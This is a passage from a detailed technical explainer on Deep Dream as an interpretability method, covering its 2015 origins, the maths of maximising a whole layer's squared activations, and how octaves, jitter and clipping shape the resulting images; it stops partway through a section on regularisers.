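# Deep Dream as an interpretability tool: what maximising a whole layer's activation reveals about a neural network

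## What Deep Dream is and what it was made to show

Deep Dream is a procedure that changes an image in many small steps so that one whole layer of a trained neural network responds to it more strongly. Three software engineers at Google, Alexander Mordvintsev, Christopher Olah and Mike Tyka, published it in the summer of 2015 as a way to find out what a network that classifies photographs has learned. The images it produces are called dreams.

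One of the first examples, in *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), began as a photograph of white clouds in a blue sky. In the resulting image, printed beside the original, swirls cover the sky, and on a closer look they contain animals, several of them part dog. The engineers enlarged four and named them Admiral Dog, Pig-Snail, Camel-Bird and Dog-Fish. They had not specified that dogs should appear. The procedure turned faint resemblances in the clouds into fur and eyes because the network had been trained on many images of animals.

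A network of the same design trained on photographs of places produces different pictures. In *Introducing DeepDream Architect* (2015), a humorous blog post, a hobbyist ran such a network on a photograph of a country house in Massachusetts, and it filled the building with extra arches. Another layer of the same network added pagodas, some of them in mid-air. The hobbyist also ran both kinds of network on a view of Columbus Circle in New York. The scene-trained one added grass to the streets and small houses to the edge of the park, while the other put bird-dog hybrids in the trees, eyes in the road and, oddly, a domed capitol in the park. Those two runs used different layers and settings, so they are only an illustration. But Mordvintsev described the same general pattern to Bailey (2019), in *DeepDream Creator Unveils Very First Images After Three Years*, saying that scene-trained networks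 tend to bring out architecture and landscapes, while the usual network tends to bring out dogs and birds.

### Layers, channels and activations

An image classifier takes a picture's pixels as numbers and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes. Google's Deep Dream code uses a classifier called GoogLeNet, also known as Inception. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues built it for the main image-recognition contest of 2014, where it set a new state of the art, and described it in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). It has 22 layers with adjustable weights, and their layer-by-layer counts add up to about 6.8 million weights. Its input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, and its output is 1,000 class scores.

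Each layer computes new numbers from those in the layer below. Most of GoogLeNet's layers are convolutional, which means that they use filters, which are small grids of weights. The layer places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the weight that falls on it, adds the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. The result is an activation, which is large where the patch matches the pattern in the filter. The layer then moves the filter and repeats the calculation with the same weights until it has covered the whole image. One filter applied at every position is a channel, and its activations form a map of where in the image the pattern occurs.

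GoogLeNet's first layer has 64 channels on a grid of 112 by 112 positions. Higher layers have coarser grids and more channels. The default target in Google's code, "inception_4c/output", is a little past the middle of the network and has 512 channels on a grid of 14 by 14, or 100,352 activations for a single image of standard size. "Inception" is the name of the network's building block, which applies filters of three sizes (1×1, 3×3 and 5×5) and a pooling branch to the same input in parallel. The pooling branch keeps the largest value in each neighbourhood. The block then stacks the resulting channels, in this case 128, 256 and 64 from the filters and 64 from the pooling branch.

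A filter in the second layer works on first-layer activations rather than pixels, so it can respond to a combination of first-layer patterns. A third-layer filter can respond to combinations of those. In a rough account by Mordvintsev and colleagues, the first layer may respond to edges and corners, intermediate layers to components such as a door or a leaf, and the last few layers to things as complex as an entire building.

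### Where the weights come from

A network's weights start out random, and training adjusts them. A program feeds the network a batch of labelled photographs and computes an error by comparing the network's scores with the labels. It then uses back-propagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus backwards through the layers, to calculate the rate at which the error would change if each weight rose slightly. These rates together are the gradient of the error. The program moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats the process with the next batch.

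The labels in this loop specify only the network's final output, not what any channel should respond to. Training adjusts the filters in between in whatever way lowers the error on the photographs supplied, so the choice of photographs matters a good deal. The dreams described above come from training on two collections.

ImageNet dates from 2009. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), it then held over 3 million labelled images in more than 5,000 categories, while the usual datasets had tens of thousands of images. It became the basis of a yearly contest, which *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) traces back to 2010. "ImageNet" usually means the version most networks learn from, which is the contest's training set as fixed in 2012. That set has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, some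 as similar as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog.

Places is a collection of photographs labelled by type of scene, such as kitchen, coast or castle. Zhou, Lapedriza and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Deep Features for Scene Recognition using Places Database*, gathered about 7 million pictures by searching image search engines for scene names paired with adjectives such as "messy" or "sunny", and paying people to remove mismatches. Their standard training set has 2,448,873 images in 205 classes, and training their first network on it took about six days on one graphics processor. Zhou, Lapedriza and colleagues (2017), in *Places*, describe a later edition with 10 million images. Networks trained on that edition usually distinguish 365 classes.

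### The gradient on the image

Back-propagation passes through the activations of every layer on its way down, and it can just as well carry on to the pixels. Suppose that the weights, written θ, stay fixed at their trained values, and pick one activation *a*. The same chain of derivatives then gives, for every pixel of the image *x*, the rate at which *a* would rise if that pixel became a little brighter. Training and image-changing are thus two uses of one calculation:

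$$\text{training:}\quad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial \theta} \qquad\qquad \text{changing the image:}\quad x \leftarrow x + \epsilon\,\frac{\partial a(\theta, x)}{\partial x}$$

Here *E* is the error on the labelled photographs, and η and ε are small step sizes. The left-hand rule changes the network to reduce *E*. The right-hand rule, gradient ascent on the image, changes the picture while keeping the network fixed. It needs no labels or training data.

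The gradient for a first-layer filter can be worked out by hand. Where the filter's activation is above zero, it equals *w*·*x* + *b*, where *w* is the filter's weights, *x* is the image patch and *b* is a constant. The gradient is therefore *w*, and each step adds a faint copy of the filter's pattern to the patch. In higher layers, the gradient depends on which units below are active, which in turn depends on the image, so the program has to recompute the gradient after every step. The starting image can therefore influence the result. For example, a patch that already faintly resembles an eye may send the ascent towards an eye when a different patch would have sent it elsewhere.

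### From single units to whole layers

The idea of searching for an input that excites a chosen part of a network was six years old by 2015. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, wanted to know what units beyond the first layer compute. First-layer filters are easy to inspect, because one can display their weights as a picture; for higher layers that no longer works. One could collect the training images to which a unit responds most strongly, but then, they pointed out, one must decide how many to keep and guess what they have in common. They proposed to treat the matter as an optimisation problem instead:

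$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\| = \rho} \; h_{ij}(\theta, x)$$

This means finding, among all images of a fixed overall strength ρ, the one that gives unit *i* of layer *j* its highest activation *h*. They called this activation maximisation. Their networks were small and had been trained on 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits and 12 by 12 pixel patches of natural images. For each unit, they ran the search nine times, starting from random noise and following the gradient to increase the unit's activation. To their surprise, most of the nine runs ended in roughly the same pattern. When they fed each unit's pattern back into the network, other units mostly did not respond to it. Both results made the method look trustworthy, though on networks far simpler than GoogLeNet.

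Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, carried the method over to a network trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. They chose a class *c* and looked for an image *I* that makes

$$S_c(I) - \lambda \|I\|_2^2$$

as large as possible, where *S<sub>c</sub>* is the network's score for the class. The second term is a regulariser, a constraint that in this case penalises extreme pixel values. They maximised the raw score because the probability that the network assigns to a class also rises when the scores of all the other classes fall, and an image that merely suppresses the competition has little to teach about the class itself. The outcome was a set of ghostly pictures in which several aspects of a class appear in one frame.

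So the tools were already available when Mordvintsev, who worked at Google in Zurich filtering spam and pornography out of search results, wrote the first version of Deep Dream at night in May 2015. Miller, in *DeepDream*, an article adapted from a book about machines and art, dates this to the early hours of 18 May, but the earliest picture that Bailey reproduces is dated 16 May, so Miller's date may be a couple of days late. Mordvintsev told Bailey that he had started by trying to make a network add detail to a real photograph. In Miller's account, the test picture showed a cat and a beagle, and Mordvintsev used only the part with the cat. The network unexpectedly added extra eyes to the cat's head and haunches, and canine features all over its body.

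The *Inceptionism* post followed on 18 June. On 1 July the engineers released their code with a second post, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka's *DeepDream* (2015), which named the method and noted that users could choose the layer and use other trained networks. The accompanying notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, starts from a cloud photograph and a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet. It mentions that the model trained on Places produced many of the pictures in the June post, which often leaves unclear which network made which picture. Within weeks the images had spread across the internet, and artists and researchers on psychedelic experience took them up too. Google froze the DeepDream code repository in December 2023, but the method is still taught, for example in fchollet's Keras tutorial *Deep Dream* (2016), which now runs on the current version of Keras.

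### The question behind the posts

The engineers' stated motive was a practical worry. People train a network by showing it examples and hoping that it extracts what matters. A fork needs a handle and two to four tines, and it can have any colour, size or orientation. A network might label forks correctly for some other reason, and its accuracy alone would not reveal this. Hence the question in *Inceptionism*: ["how do you check that the network has correctly learned the right features?"]

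"Inceptionism: Going Deeper into Neural Networks" first describes the method that Simonyan and colleagues had used, with a stronger regulariser. The method starts from noise and adjusts the pixels until the network gives a chosen class a high score, while keeping neighbouring pixels correlated as they are in real photographs. The resulting picture helps to check what the network has learned about the class. Tines in the picture for "fork" are a good sign, but the pictures for "dumbbell" revealed a fault because they included a weightlifter's arm attached to the dumbbell.

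Deep Dream removes the choice of class, which the engineers described as letting the network decide what to amplify. A person picks the photograph and the layer, but not what gets amplified. The procedure raises the sum of the squared activations of the whole layer, and the channels that already respond to the photograph contribute most to that sum. If a cloud looks slightly like a bird, the first step makes it a little more bird-like, the bird-related activations rise, and the next step pushes harder in the same direction. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, class Deep Dream as activation maximisation applied to all the units of a layer at once. Feature visualisation more commonly maximises one channel at a time.

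Mordvintsev and colleagues also ran the procedure repeatedly on its own output, zooming in slightly each time, and found that they could start from random noise. They wrote that the picture then comes purely from the network. That slightly overstates the case, because people still choose the layer, the step size and the zoom. But the buildings and arches that fill the images they made from noise with the Places network can't have come from a starting photograph.

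Maximising a whole layer instead of a chosen class makes errors harder to recognise. With a fork or a dumbbell, one knows beforehand what ought to appear, so an arm in the picture counts as an error. There is no such expectation for a layer of 512 channels. A sky full of dogs might mean that the network relies too much on dogs, or that it has learned exactly what a training set with many dogs required, and the picture looks the same either way. The engineers claimed fairly little for the layer version. They wrote that it gives a "qualitative sense" of how abstract a layer's features are, and they offered no measurements. Their closing claim, that the techniques help to "check what the network has learned during training", covers both versions, but the one failure they caught came from the version with a chosen class.

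## What maximising a whole layer does to an image

How much one can read into a dream depends on what exactly the procedure maximises. Write *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on for the activations of the chosen layer when the network receives the image *x*. The layer objective is half the sum of their squares:

$$F(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i a_i(x)^2$$

The half is there only to cancel a 2 in the derivative.

### From the objective to the pixels

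Gradient ascent needs the rate at which *F* rises with each pixel value *x<sub>j</sub>*. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j} = \sum_i a_i\,\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x_j} \qquad\text{or, for all pixels at once,}\qquad \nabla F = J^{\top}a$$

Here *a* is the vector of all the activations, and *J*, the Jacobian, is the matrix of their derivatives, with one row for each activation and one column for each pixel value. One can therefore display each row as a picture, which shows the small change to the image that raises that row's activation fastest. The gradient of *F* is the sum of these pictures, each multiplied by the current value of its activation.

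For the default layer in Google's code and an image of standard size, *J* would have about 15 billion entries. Programs don't have to store it, because back-propagation takes any vector *v* at a layer and computes *J*ᵀ*v* at the pixels. Visualisation methods differ mostly in their choice of *v*, and Deep Dream uses *v* = *a*.

The 2015 code implements this choice in one line. Caffe, the software library it runs on, stores each layer's activations in an array called `data` and the signal that back-propagation will carry down in another called `diff`. The program in *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* runs the image up to the chosen layer, copies that layer's activations into `diff` with `dst.diff[:] = dst.data`, and then back-propagates from there to the pixels, without ever computing *F* itself.

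Setting the gradient at the layer equal to the activations gives exactly the gradient of *F* at that layer, because the derivative of ½*a*² with respect to *a* is *a*. Guerzhoy (2016), in the lecture slides *Deep Dream*, tells students to do this but calls it a hack, "not the gradient at all". Johnson (2022), in *Visualizing Models and Generating Images*, gives the same recipe and rightly presents it as equivalent to an ordinary maximisation.

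The notebook's text describes the aim as maximising the L2 norm of the activations, ‖*a*‖, which is the square root of the sum of squares. The gradient of the norm is

$$\nabla \|a\| = \frac{J^{\top}a}{\|a\|}$$

which points in the same direction as the gradient of *F* and differs only in length. The code discards the length anyway. Before each step it divides the gradient by the mean absolute value of its entries and multiplies the result by 1.5, so pixel values change by 1.5 on average, on a scale of 0 to 255, however large or small the gradient was. Maximising the norm, its square or half its square therefore gives the same dream.

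Scale matters when maximising several layers together, because a layer with larger numbers would dominate. The Keras version by fchollet uses four layers. It divides each layer's sum of squares by the layer's number of activations, then applies weights that rise from 1 for the lowest layer to 2.5 for the highest.

### More of whatever is already there

Each activation in *J*ᵀ*a* changes the pixels in proportion to its own size. If two activations are equally sensitive to the image, and one is 10 and the other is 1, the first has ten times the influence on the next step, while an activation of zero has no influence. Zeros are common because most layers end in a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative totals with zero. A channel whose total is negative at some position therefore contributes nothing to the step from that position, even if a modest change to the image would have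 made the total positive.

Mordvintsev and colleagues phrase the resulting instruction to the network as "Whatever you see there, I want more of it!" Guerzhoy's slogan is "make the rich get richer". In his slides, he explains that no single change to the image can raise all the strong activations at once, so Deep Dream gives the most weight to those that are already strongest.

Squaring an activation removes its sign, so on a layer without a ReLU, where activations can be negative, the same procedure would push the negative ones further below zero. "More of it" accurately describes the procedure only on layers where activations can't be negative, such as the default layer.

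### A layer simple enough to solve

A layer with no ReLU and no added constants shows how far this favouring of the strong goes, because one can solve it exactly. Its activations are *a* = *Wx* for a fixed matrix *W*, so the Jacobian is *W* for every image and the gradient is *W*ᵀ*Wx*. With η now standing for the step size on the image, and without normalising the step, one step of ascent is

$$x \;\leftarrow\; x + \eta\, W^{\top}W x \;=\; (I + \eta\, W^{\top}W)\,x$$

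where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves an image as it is. Each step multiplies the image by the same matrix.

For any *W*, there are perpendicular directions in the space of images, called singular vectors, that *W* stretches by fixed factors. Each direction is a pattern, and its factor, σ, is the layer's gain for that pattern. A step multiplies the amount of each pattern in the image by 1 + ησ². The pattern with the highest gain grows fastest, so the image turns towards it as long as the starting image contained at least a trace of it.

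If two patterns with gains of 3 and 2 each drive a separate channel, and η is 0.1, one step multiplies the first pattern by 1.9 and the second by 1.4.

| Start (stronger : weaker) | After ten steps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 613 : 29 | about 21 to 1 |
| 1 : 10 | 613 : 289 | about 2 to 1 |

A gain only 1.5 times as large produces a lead of 21 to 1 within ten steps. In the second row, the photograph starts with ten times as much of the weaker pattern as of the stronger one. The stronger pattern overtakes it on the eighth step and leads by about 2 to 1 by the tenth. Ten steps can therefore reverse a large head start, but the head start still affects the result, so an image at that stage reflects both the photograph and the layer's gains.

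Repeatedly multiplying by *W*ᵀ*W* is called the power method, a standard way to find the direction that a matrix stretches most. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2017) uses a generalised form of it, multiplying alternately by a hidden layer's Jacobian and its transpose, to find the small changes to an image that disturb the layer most. Deep Dream's step also adds *I*, which carries the old picture over into the new one and slows the separation of the two patterns. Without *I*, they would have gone from equal parts to more than 3,000 to 1 in ten steps.

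Most of the 21-to-1 lead comes from feedback, as a comparison with a close relative of Deep Dream shows. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, call this method caricaturization and count Google's pictures as examples of it. Their version records the positive activations of the starting photograph once, as *a*₀, and then maximises the inner product of *a*₀ with the current activations. Its gradient is *J*ᵀ*a*₀. On a layer with a ReLU, the first step goes in exactly the same direction as Deep Dream's, but afterwards *a*₀ stays fixed, while Deep Dream uses the new activations at each step. In the example above, ten steps with fixed weights turn equal parts into a ratio of only 2 to 1. From the 1-to-10 start, the weaker pattern would still be ahead by 5 to 1.

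The example exaggerates the speed, because no pattern can grow 613-fold in an image whose pixel values stop at 255. Pixel values need limits anyway. Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that in a network without normalisation layers, stretching the range of pixel values raises the activations just as much, even if no new pattern appears. The real code also normalises its steps, which has the same effect as shrinking η while the gradient grows. The strongest pattern then takes longer to outgrow the others, though in a linear layer it still does.

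### What changes in a real network

A layer in GoogLeNet is approximately linear only for small changes to the image. Adding a small δ to an image *x* changes the layer's activations by roughly *J*(*x*)δ, where *J*(*x*) is the layer's Jacobian at *x*. Because the Jacobian depends on the image, maximising the layer need not push every image towards the same strongest pattern.

A small change to the example shows how much this can matter. If the stronger channel has a ReLU and a constant of −4, its activation is 3*u* − 4 when that is positive and zero otherwise, where *u* is the amount of its pattern in the image. At the starting value of *u* = 1, the total is −1, so the activation is zero and the channel gets no push. After ten steps *u* is still 1, while the weaker pattern has grown to 29. The higher gain had no effect because the pattern never reached the threshold. In a real network the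 patterns overlap, so the growth of one can switch on channels for another, but a channel that stays off contributes nothing, even if it might have responded strongly to a different photograph.

This fits what Mordvintsev and colleagues saw when they applied the procedure to different kinds of photograph. Horizon lines tended to fill with towers and pagodas, rocks and trees turned into buildings, and birds and insects appeared in pictures of leaves. Filters also respond to limited areas, so different patterns can dominate in different parts of one picture.

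When the engineers ran the process repeatedly with zooming, the original photograph eventually became irrelevant, but the images still did not settle on a single pattern. The notebook describes an endless stream in which some patterns recur more often than others, "suggestive of basins of attraction", meaning sets of starting points from which a process ends up in the same place. This observation comes from looking at the frames, not from counting patterns. It is roughly what one would expect of a non-linear layer, which can have many local peaks, whereas the linear layer had a single winning direction.

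An actual run also departs from the linear example. fchollet's tutorial prints its objective before each step. At the smallest image size, the objective climbs from 0.45 to 5.69 over the first 20 values, and every increase after the first step is between 0.22 and 0.34. In the linear example, the objective would soon more than triple at every step. Normalised steps explain much of the difference, but probably not all of it. In a linear layer, the increases should still grow as the image changes, because the objective is a square, but here they shrink slightly. This suggests that the network's response stops being linear within the first 20 steps.

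### Other things one could maximise

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, set out a range of possible objectives and match them to questions. To study an individual feature, one maximises a single neuron, meaning one channel at one position, or a whole channel. To study a layer as a whole, one uses the Deep Dream objective. The objectives differ in the signal that the program hands to back-propagation:

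| Target | Quantity maximised | Signal handed to back-propagation |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron | activation of channel *c* at position *p* | 1 at that channel and position, 0 elsewhere |
| One channel | sum of channel *c* over all positions | 1 at every position of channel *c*, 0 elsewhere |
| One class | score of the class before conversion to a probability | 1 at that class, 0 elsewhere |
| Mean of a layer | sum of all *n* activations, divided by *n* | 1/*n* everywhere |
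| Sum of squares (Deep Dream) | ½Σ*a*² | the activations themselves |

The signal depends on the image only when the objective is the sum of squares of the layer's activations. For a neuron, a channel or a class, a person chooses in advance what to increase, while maximising the mean pushes every activation up equally.

The name Deep Dream is used both for maximising the mean of a layer's activations and for maximising the sum of their squares. TensorFlow's tutorial *DeepDream* describes its objective as the sum of the activations in the chosen layers, but its code takes the mean of each layer and adds the means together, without squaring anything. An activation of 0.1 therefore has the same weight as an activation of 10. The photograph still has some influence, because ReLUs block the gradient wherever their output is zero.

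In the linear example, ten steps on the plain sum of activations take the two patterns from equal parts to a ratio of only 4 to 3. From the 1-to-10 start, the weaker pattern still leads 3 to 1. Anyone using a dream to argue what a layer responds to most strongly should therefore check which objective produced it. An image from the TensorFlow code is weaker evidence on that point than one from Google's original notebook or the Keras tutorial, which both use squares.

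Published descriptions of the objective also vary. *LucidDream* (2019), a paper on applying the method to video, gives the original objective as the sum of squares of one feature map, which is a single channel, but Google's code uses every channel of its default layer. To control what appears, the paper instead maximises the square of one class's score, and its example fills a video clip with cockroaches. Unlike a ReLU's output, a class score can be negative. The gradient of *S*² is 2*S*∇*S*, so if the score starts below zero, gradient ascent lowers it further. Maximising the score itself avoids this.

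Even an objective that names one unit does not isolate that unit. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of the hartebeest, an African antelope. An image that maximises the "hartebeest" score is likely to excite the "impala" unit too, since the two animals look alike, and the unit one aimed at may not even end up as the most active in its layer. To get an image that is specific to one unit, they recommend maximising the logarithm of its softmax value:

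$$\log s_i = a_i - \log \sum_j e^{a_j}$$

A classifier reports the softmax value *s<sub>i</sub>* as the probability of class *i*. The subtracted term penalises an image that also excites the competing units. Earlier researchers had avoided maximising the probability because it gave poor pictures. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the optimisation was at fault, since the gradient of *s<sub>i</sub>* contains *s<sub>i</sub>* as a factor and nearly vanishes while the class is still improbable. Taking the logarithm removes this factor. The change affects only the gradient's length, as with the norm and its square, so a program that normalises its steps would get the same picture with or without the logarithm. *Feature Visualization* also mentions difficult optimisation as a possible explanation, but reports better-looking pictures from the raw scores.

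The 2015 notebook contains another objective, between a fixed target and Deep Dream. The user supplies a second photograph as a guide, here a picture of flowers, and the program records its activations at a fairly low layer. For each position in the image being changed, the program finds the position in the guide whose activations have the largest inner product with the current ones. It then starts back-propagation from those activations instead of the image's own. The image takes on some of the guide's look, although the network and its training data stay the same. A change in a dream's content is therefore not by itself evidence of a change in what the network learned.

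### One channel or many

Suppose a layer responds to dogs. It might do so through one channel that is active only for dogs, or through a combination of many channels, none of which is specific to dogs. A sky full of dogs does not show which is the case, because the sum of squares does not distinguish between the two.

The reason is that a sum of squares is a squared length, and rotation preserves length. Let *R* be a matrix that rotates the vector of activations, so that *R*ᵀ*R* = *I*, and replace *a* with *Ra*. The Jacobian becomes *RJ*, and

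$$\|Ra\|^2 = a^{\top}R^{\top}R\,a = \|a\|^2, \qquad (RJ)^{\top}(Ra) = J^{\top}R^{\top}R\,a = J^{\top}a$$

Rotating a layer's channel activations doesn't change the sum of their squares for any image, so the gradient, every step and the finished dream also stay the same. With two channels, for example, one rotation turns the activations (5, 0) into (3, 4). The response moves from a single channel to both, but the sum of squares is 25 each time. The rotation does change the other objectives. The mean rises from 2.5 to 3.5, and maximising the first channel alone would now give a different picture.

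Deep Dream's invariance to rotation matters because researchers do not yet know whether channels are the natural units. *Feature Visualization* reports mixed evidence. Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that random directions, or random combinations of channels, seemed as meaningful as single channels. Bau, Zhou and colleagues, who rotated a trained layer to test this, found single channels interpretable more often. In the experience of Olah and his co-authors, random directions often look interpretable, but less often than channels do. Researchers can examine a particular combination by maximising a weighted sum of channels, which the feature visualisation library Lucent supports alongside single neurons and single channels.

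Unlike rotating the layer, rescaling a channel changes the dream. In a ReLU network, one can double a channel's activations by doubling all the weights and the constant that feed into it, then halve the weights the next layer applies to them. The network's class scores stay exactly the same, but the channel's contribution to the sum of squares becomes four times as large. Doing this to the channel with the gain of 2 in the worked example would raise its gain to 4. After ten steps from equal parts, its pattern would then be ahead by 23 to 1 instead of behind by 21 to 1.

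## How to run Deep Dream and which choices shape the result

The layer objective determines only the direction of each step. A working program also needs a step size, an image size and a number of steps, all of which affect the picture. The 2015 notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, handles them in two short functions.

### The procedure with the 2015 defaults

The program takes a photograph, a trained network and the name of a layer, by default "inception_4c/output". It then works as follows:

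1. Subtract the average colour of the training images from the photograph, because the network expects its input in that form.
2. Shrink the photograph by a factor of 1.4 three times in a row. Together with the original, this gives four sizes, called octaves. Start with the smallest.
3. Shift the image by a random number of pixels, up to 32 in either direction, both horizontally and vertically. Pixels that leave at one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. This shift is the jitter.
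4. Run the shifted image through the network up to the chosen layer, then back-propagate that layer's activations to the pixels to get the gradient.
5. Divide the gradient by the mean absolute value of its entries, multiply it by 1.5 and add it to the image.
6. Undo the shift and clip the image, so that colour values below 0 become 0 and values above 255 become 255.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until this octave has had ten steps of ascent.
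8. Subtract the photograph at this size from the image, which leaves only the detail that the ascent has added. Enlarge this detail to the next octave's size, add it to the photograph at that size, and go back to step 3. After the largest octave, stop and keep the image.

The notebook's photograph of the sky measures 1024 by 575 pixels, so the octaves come out roughly like this:

| Octave | Size in pixels | Share of the width that a 100-pixel pattern fills |
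|---|---|---|
| 1 | 373 × 210 | 27% |
| 2 | 522 × 294 | 19% |
| 3 | 731 × 411 | 14% |
| 4 | 1024 × 575 | 10% |

Each octave has about half as many pixels as the next. The run takes ten steps at each of four sizes, for a total of 40. Each step changes the colour values by 1.5 grey levels on average before clipping, though some values change much more than others. If every step pushed each value in the same direction, the dream would differ from the photograph by about 60 grey levels on average. Real runs differ by less because some steps partly undo others.

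In symbols, let *p<sub>k</sub>* be the photograph at octave *k*, *d<sub>k</sub>* the added detail, and *U* the enlargement to the next size. Then

$$x_k^{\text{start}} = p_k + U(d_{k-1}), \qquad d_k = x_k^{\text{end}} - p_k, \qquad d_0 = 0$$

Enlarging an image blurs it. Because the program takes *p<sub>k</sub>* from the original each time, only the added detail gets blurred, and the next ten steps work on that detail again. Later versions do this differently. TensorFlow's *DeepDream* tutorial shrinks the photograph to 59% of its width and then enlarges the whole picture from octave to octave, so the photograph never recovers its finest detail. fchollet's version restores the lost detail only after the ascent at each size has finished, so in the last octave the network works on a slightly blurred photograph.

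### What goes wrong without each device

Without the division in step 5, a step size that suits one layer might barely change the image for another layer, or wreck it. *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow*, Mordvintsev's 2016 rewrite of the program for the TensorFlow library, gives this reason for normalising in a comment (izgzhen's copy, 2018). Without the division, the steps would also grow during a run, because the gradient contains the activations as a factor. With it, a photograph that barely activates the layer changes as much per step as one that activates it strongly, so a vivid dream doesn't show that the layer responded strongly to the original.

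Octaves vary the size of the patterns. TensorFlow's tutorial first runs the ascent at a single size and notes that the result is noisy and low in resolution, and that the patterns all seem to have the same granularity. They do because a filter covers a fixed number of pixels whatever the size of the image, and the network learned its filters on images 224 pixels across. At full size, a 100-pixel pattern fills only a tenth of the sky photograph's width. The same pattern formed in the first octave fills more than a quarter, and three enlargements stretch it to about 274 pixels. Later octaves then draw finer patterns over it. In *Feature Visualization II*, a series of experiments, the independent blogger blbadger similarly found that raising the resolution of the input made the added details smaller relative to the picture.

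The objective values that fchollet's program prints fall sharply when it enlarges the image between octaves. The smallest octave ends at 5.69 or a little more, and the next begins at 1.11, after the program has enlarged the image by a factor of 1.4. At the next change of size, the value falls from 8.30 to 1.27. The objective is an average over positions, so the larger number of pixels can't explain these drops. The patterns activate the layers much less when they are 40% larger and slightly blurred. Each octave therefore has to build up most of its activation again, and the small patterns in a finished dream come more from the last octave than from the first.

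Jitter suppresses grid-like noise by shifting the image at each step. GoogLeNet computes the default layer at one position for every 16 pixels in each direction. Without shifts, each pixel would keep the same place relative to that grid, and the network's structure would favour the same pixels at every step. Shifts of up to 32 pixels give 256 different alignments with the grid, so the favoured pixels change from step to step. In *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) found that Deep Dream produced severe artefacts when the image stayed in a fixed position and milder ones when its position changed at each step.

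Researchers disagree about how much jitter matters once other constraints are in place. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that jitter gave larger and crisper structures when they maximised the "tree frog" unit of AlexNet, an earlier ImageNet classifier. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, saw no improvement from adding jitter to a good smoothness penalty. Both groups judged the images by eye. Deep Dream has no smoothness penalty, so the second result gives little reason to leave jitter out.

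Clipping puts a hard limit on pixel values, which keeps the ascent from raising the activations merely by increasing contrast. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that with a hard limit alone, pixels tended to end up at the extremes, and they added a penalty that grows as values approach the limit. Deep Dream works without the penalty, perhaps because 40 small steps are too few for most pixels to reach the extremes.

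Anyone comparing dreams from different programs should look at the settings first. The Keras and TensorFlow versions both use Inception V3, a successor to GoogLeNet, and differ from the original in almost everything else:

| | Caffe (2015) | Keras | TensorFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | inception_4c/output | mixed4 to mixed7 | mixed3 and mixed5 |
| Objective | squares | squares | mean |
| Octaves | 4, ratio 1.4 | 3, ratio 1.4 | 5, ratio 1.3 |
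| Steps in all | 40 | 60 | 500 |
| Typical change per step, in grey levels | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Random shift | up to 32 pixels | none | up to 512 pixels |

The TensorFlow column describes the tutorial's final version, which splits large images into tiles 512 pixels wide to save memory. Its random shifts also prevent seams between tiles. This version takes more than twelve times as many steps as the original, so it can change the photograph much more.

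### High-frequency noise

Jitter and octaves partly remedy a general problem with activation maximisation. Raising a channel's activation without constraining the image usually produces noise, in which rapid changes between neighbouring pixels look like static to a person but excite the network strongly. *Feature Visualization* reports that carefully tuning the step size doesn't help. After a long run, some of what the channel really detects tends to appear too, but the noise dominates.

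Part of the noise comes from how gradients are back-propagated through the network. Many convolutional layers have a stride of 2, meaning the filter moves two pixels at a time. Each filter position passes its share of the gradient to every pixel it covers. If the filter's width is not a multiple of the stride, some pixels lie under more filter positions than others. With a width of 3 and a stride of 2, pixels along a row alternate between one position and two, and in two dimensions the counts differ by up to a factor of four. GoogLeNet's first filters are 7 pixels wide with a stride of 2, so a pixel lies under 9, 12 or 16 positions. This layer adds a faint checkerboard to the gradient, and further strided layers can add coarser ones.

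Max pooling, the operation in GoogLeNet's pooling branches, may also cause artifacts. Backpropagation sends the whole gradient to the position that held the largest value and none to its neighbours. Odena and colleagues believe this causes the less regular noise they saw alongside the checkerboards.

*Feature Visualization* acknowledges that neither mechanism fully explains the noise, since the network does respond to these patterns. They resemble adversarial examples, which are images with small, deliberate changes that make a classifier give a wrong answer, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) links them to the same lack of robustness. The noise therefore partly reflects how the network behaves, and removing it makes the picture readable but hides that behaviour.

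### Three families of regulariser

*Feature Visualization* sorts the remedies into frequency penalties, random transformations and learned priors.

A frequency penalty subtracts from the objective a measure of how much neighbouring pixels differ. The best-known measure is total variation. For a single row of pixels in one colour, it is

$$V_\beta(x) = \sum_u |x_{u+1} - x_u|^{\beta}$$

where the exponent β is usually between 1 and 2. Three rows with 100 gaps between neighbouring pixels show how it works:

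| Row | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual rise from −1 to 1 | 2 | 0.04 |
| One sharp edge from −1 to 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Alternating −1 and 1 | 200 | 400 |

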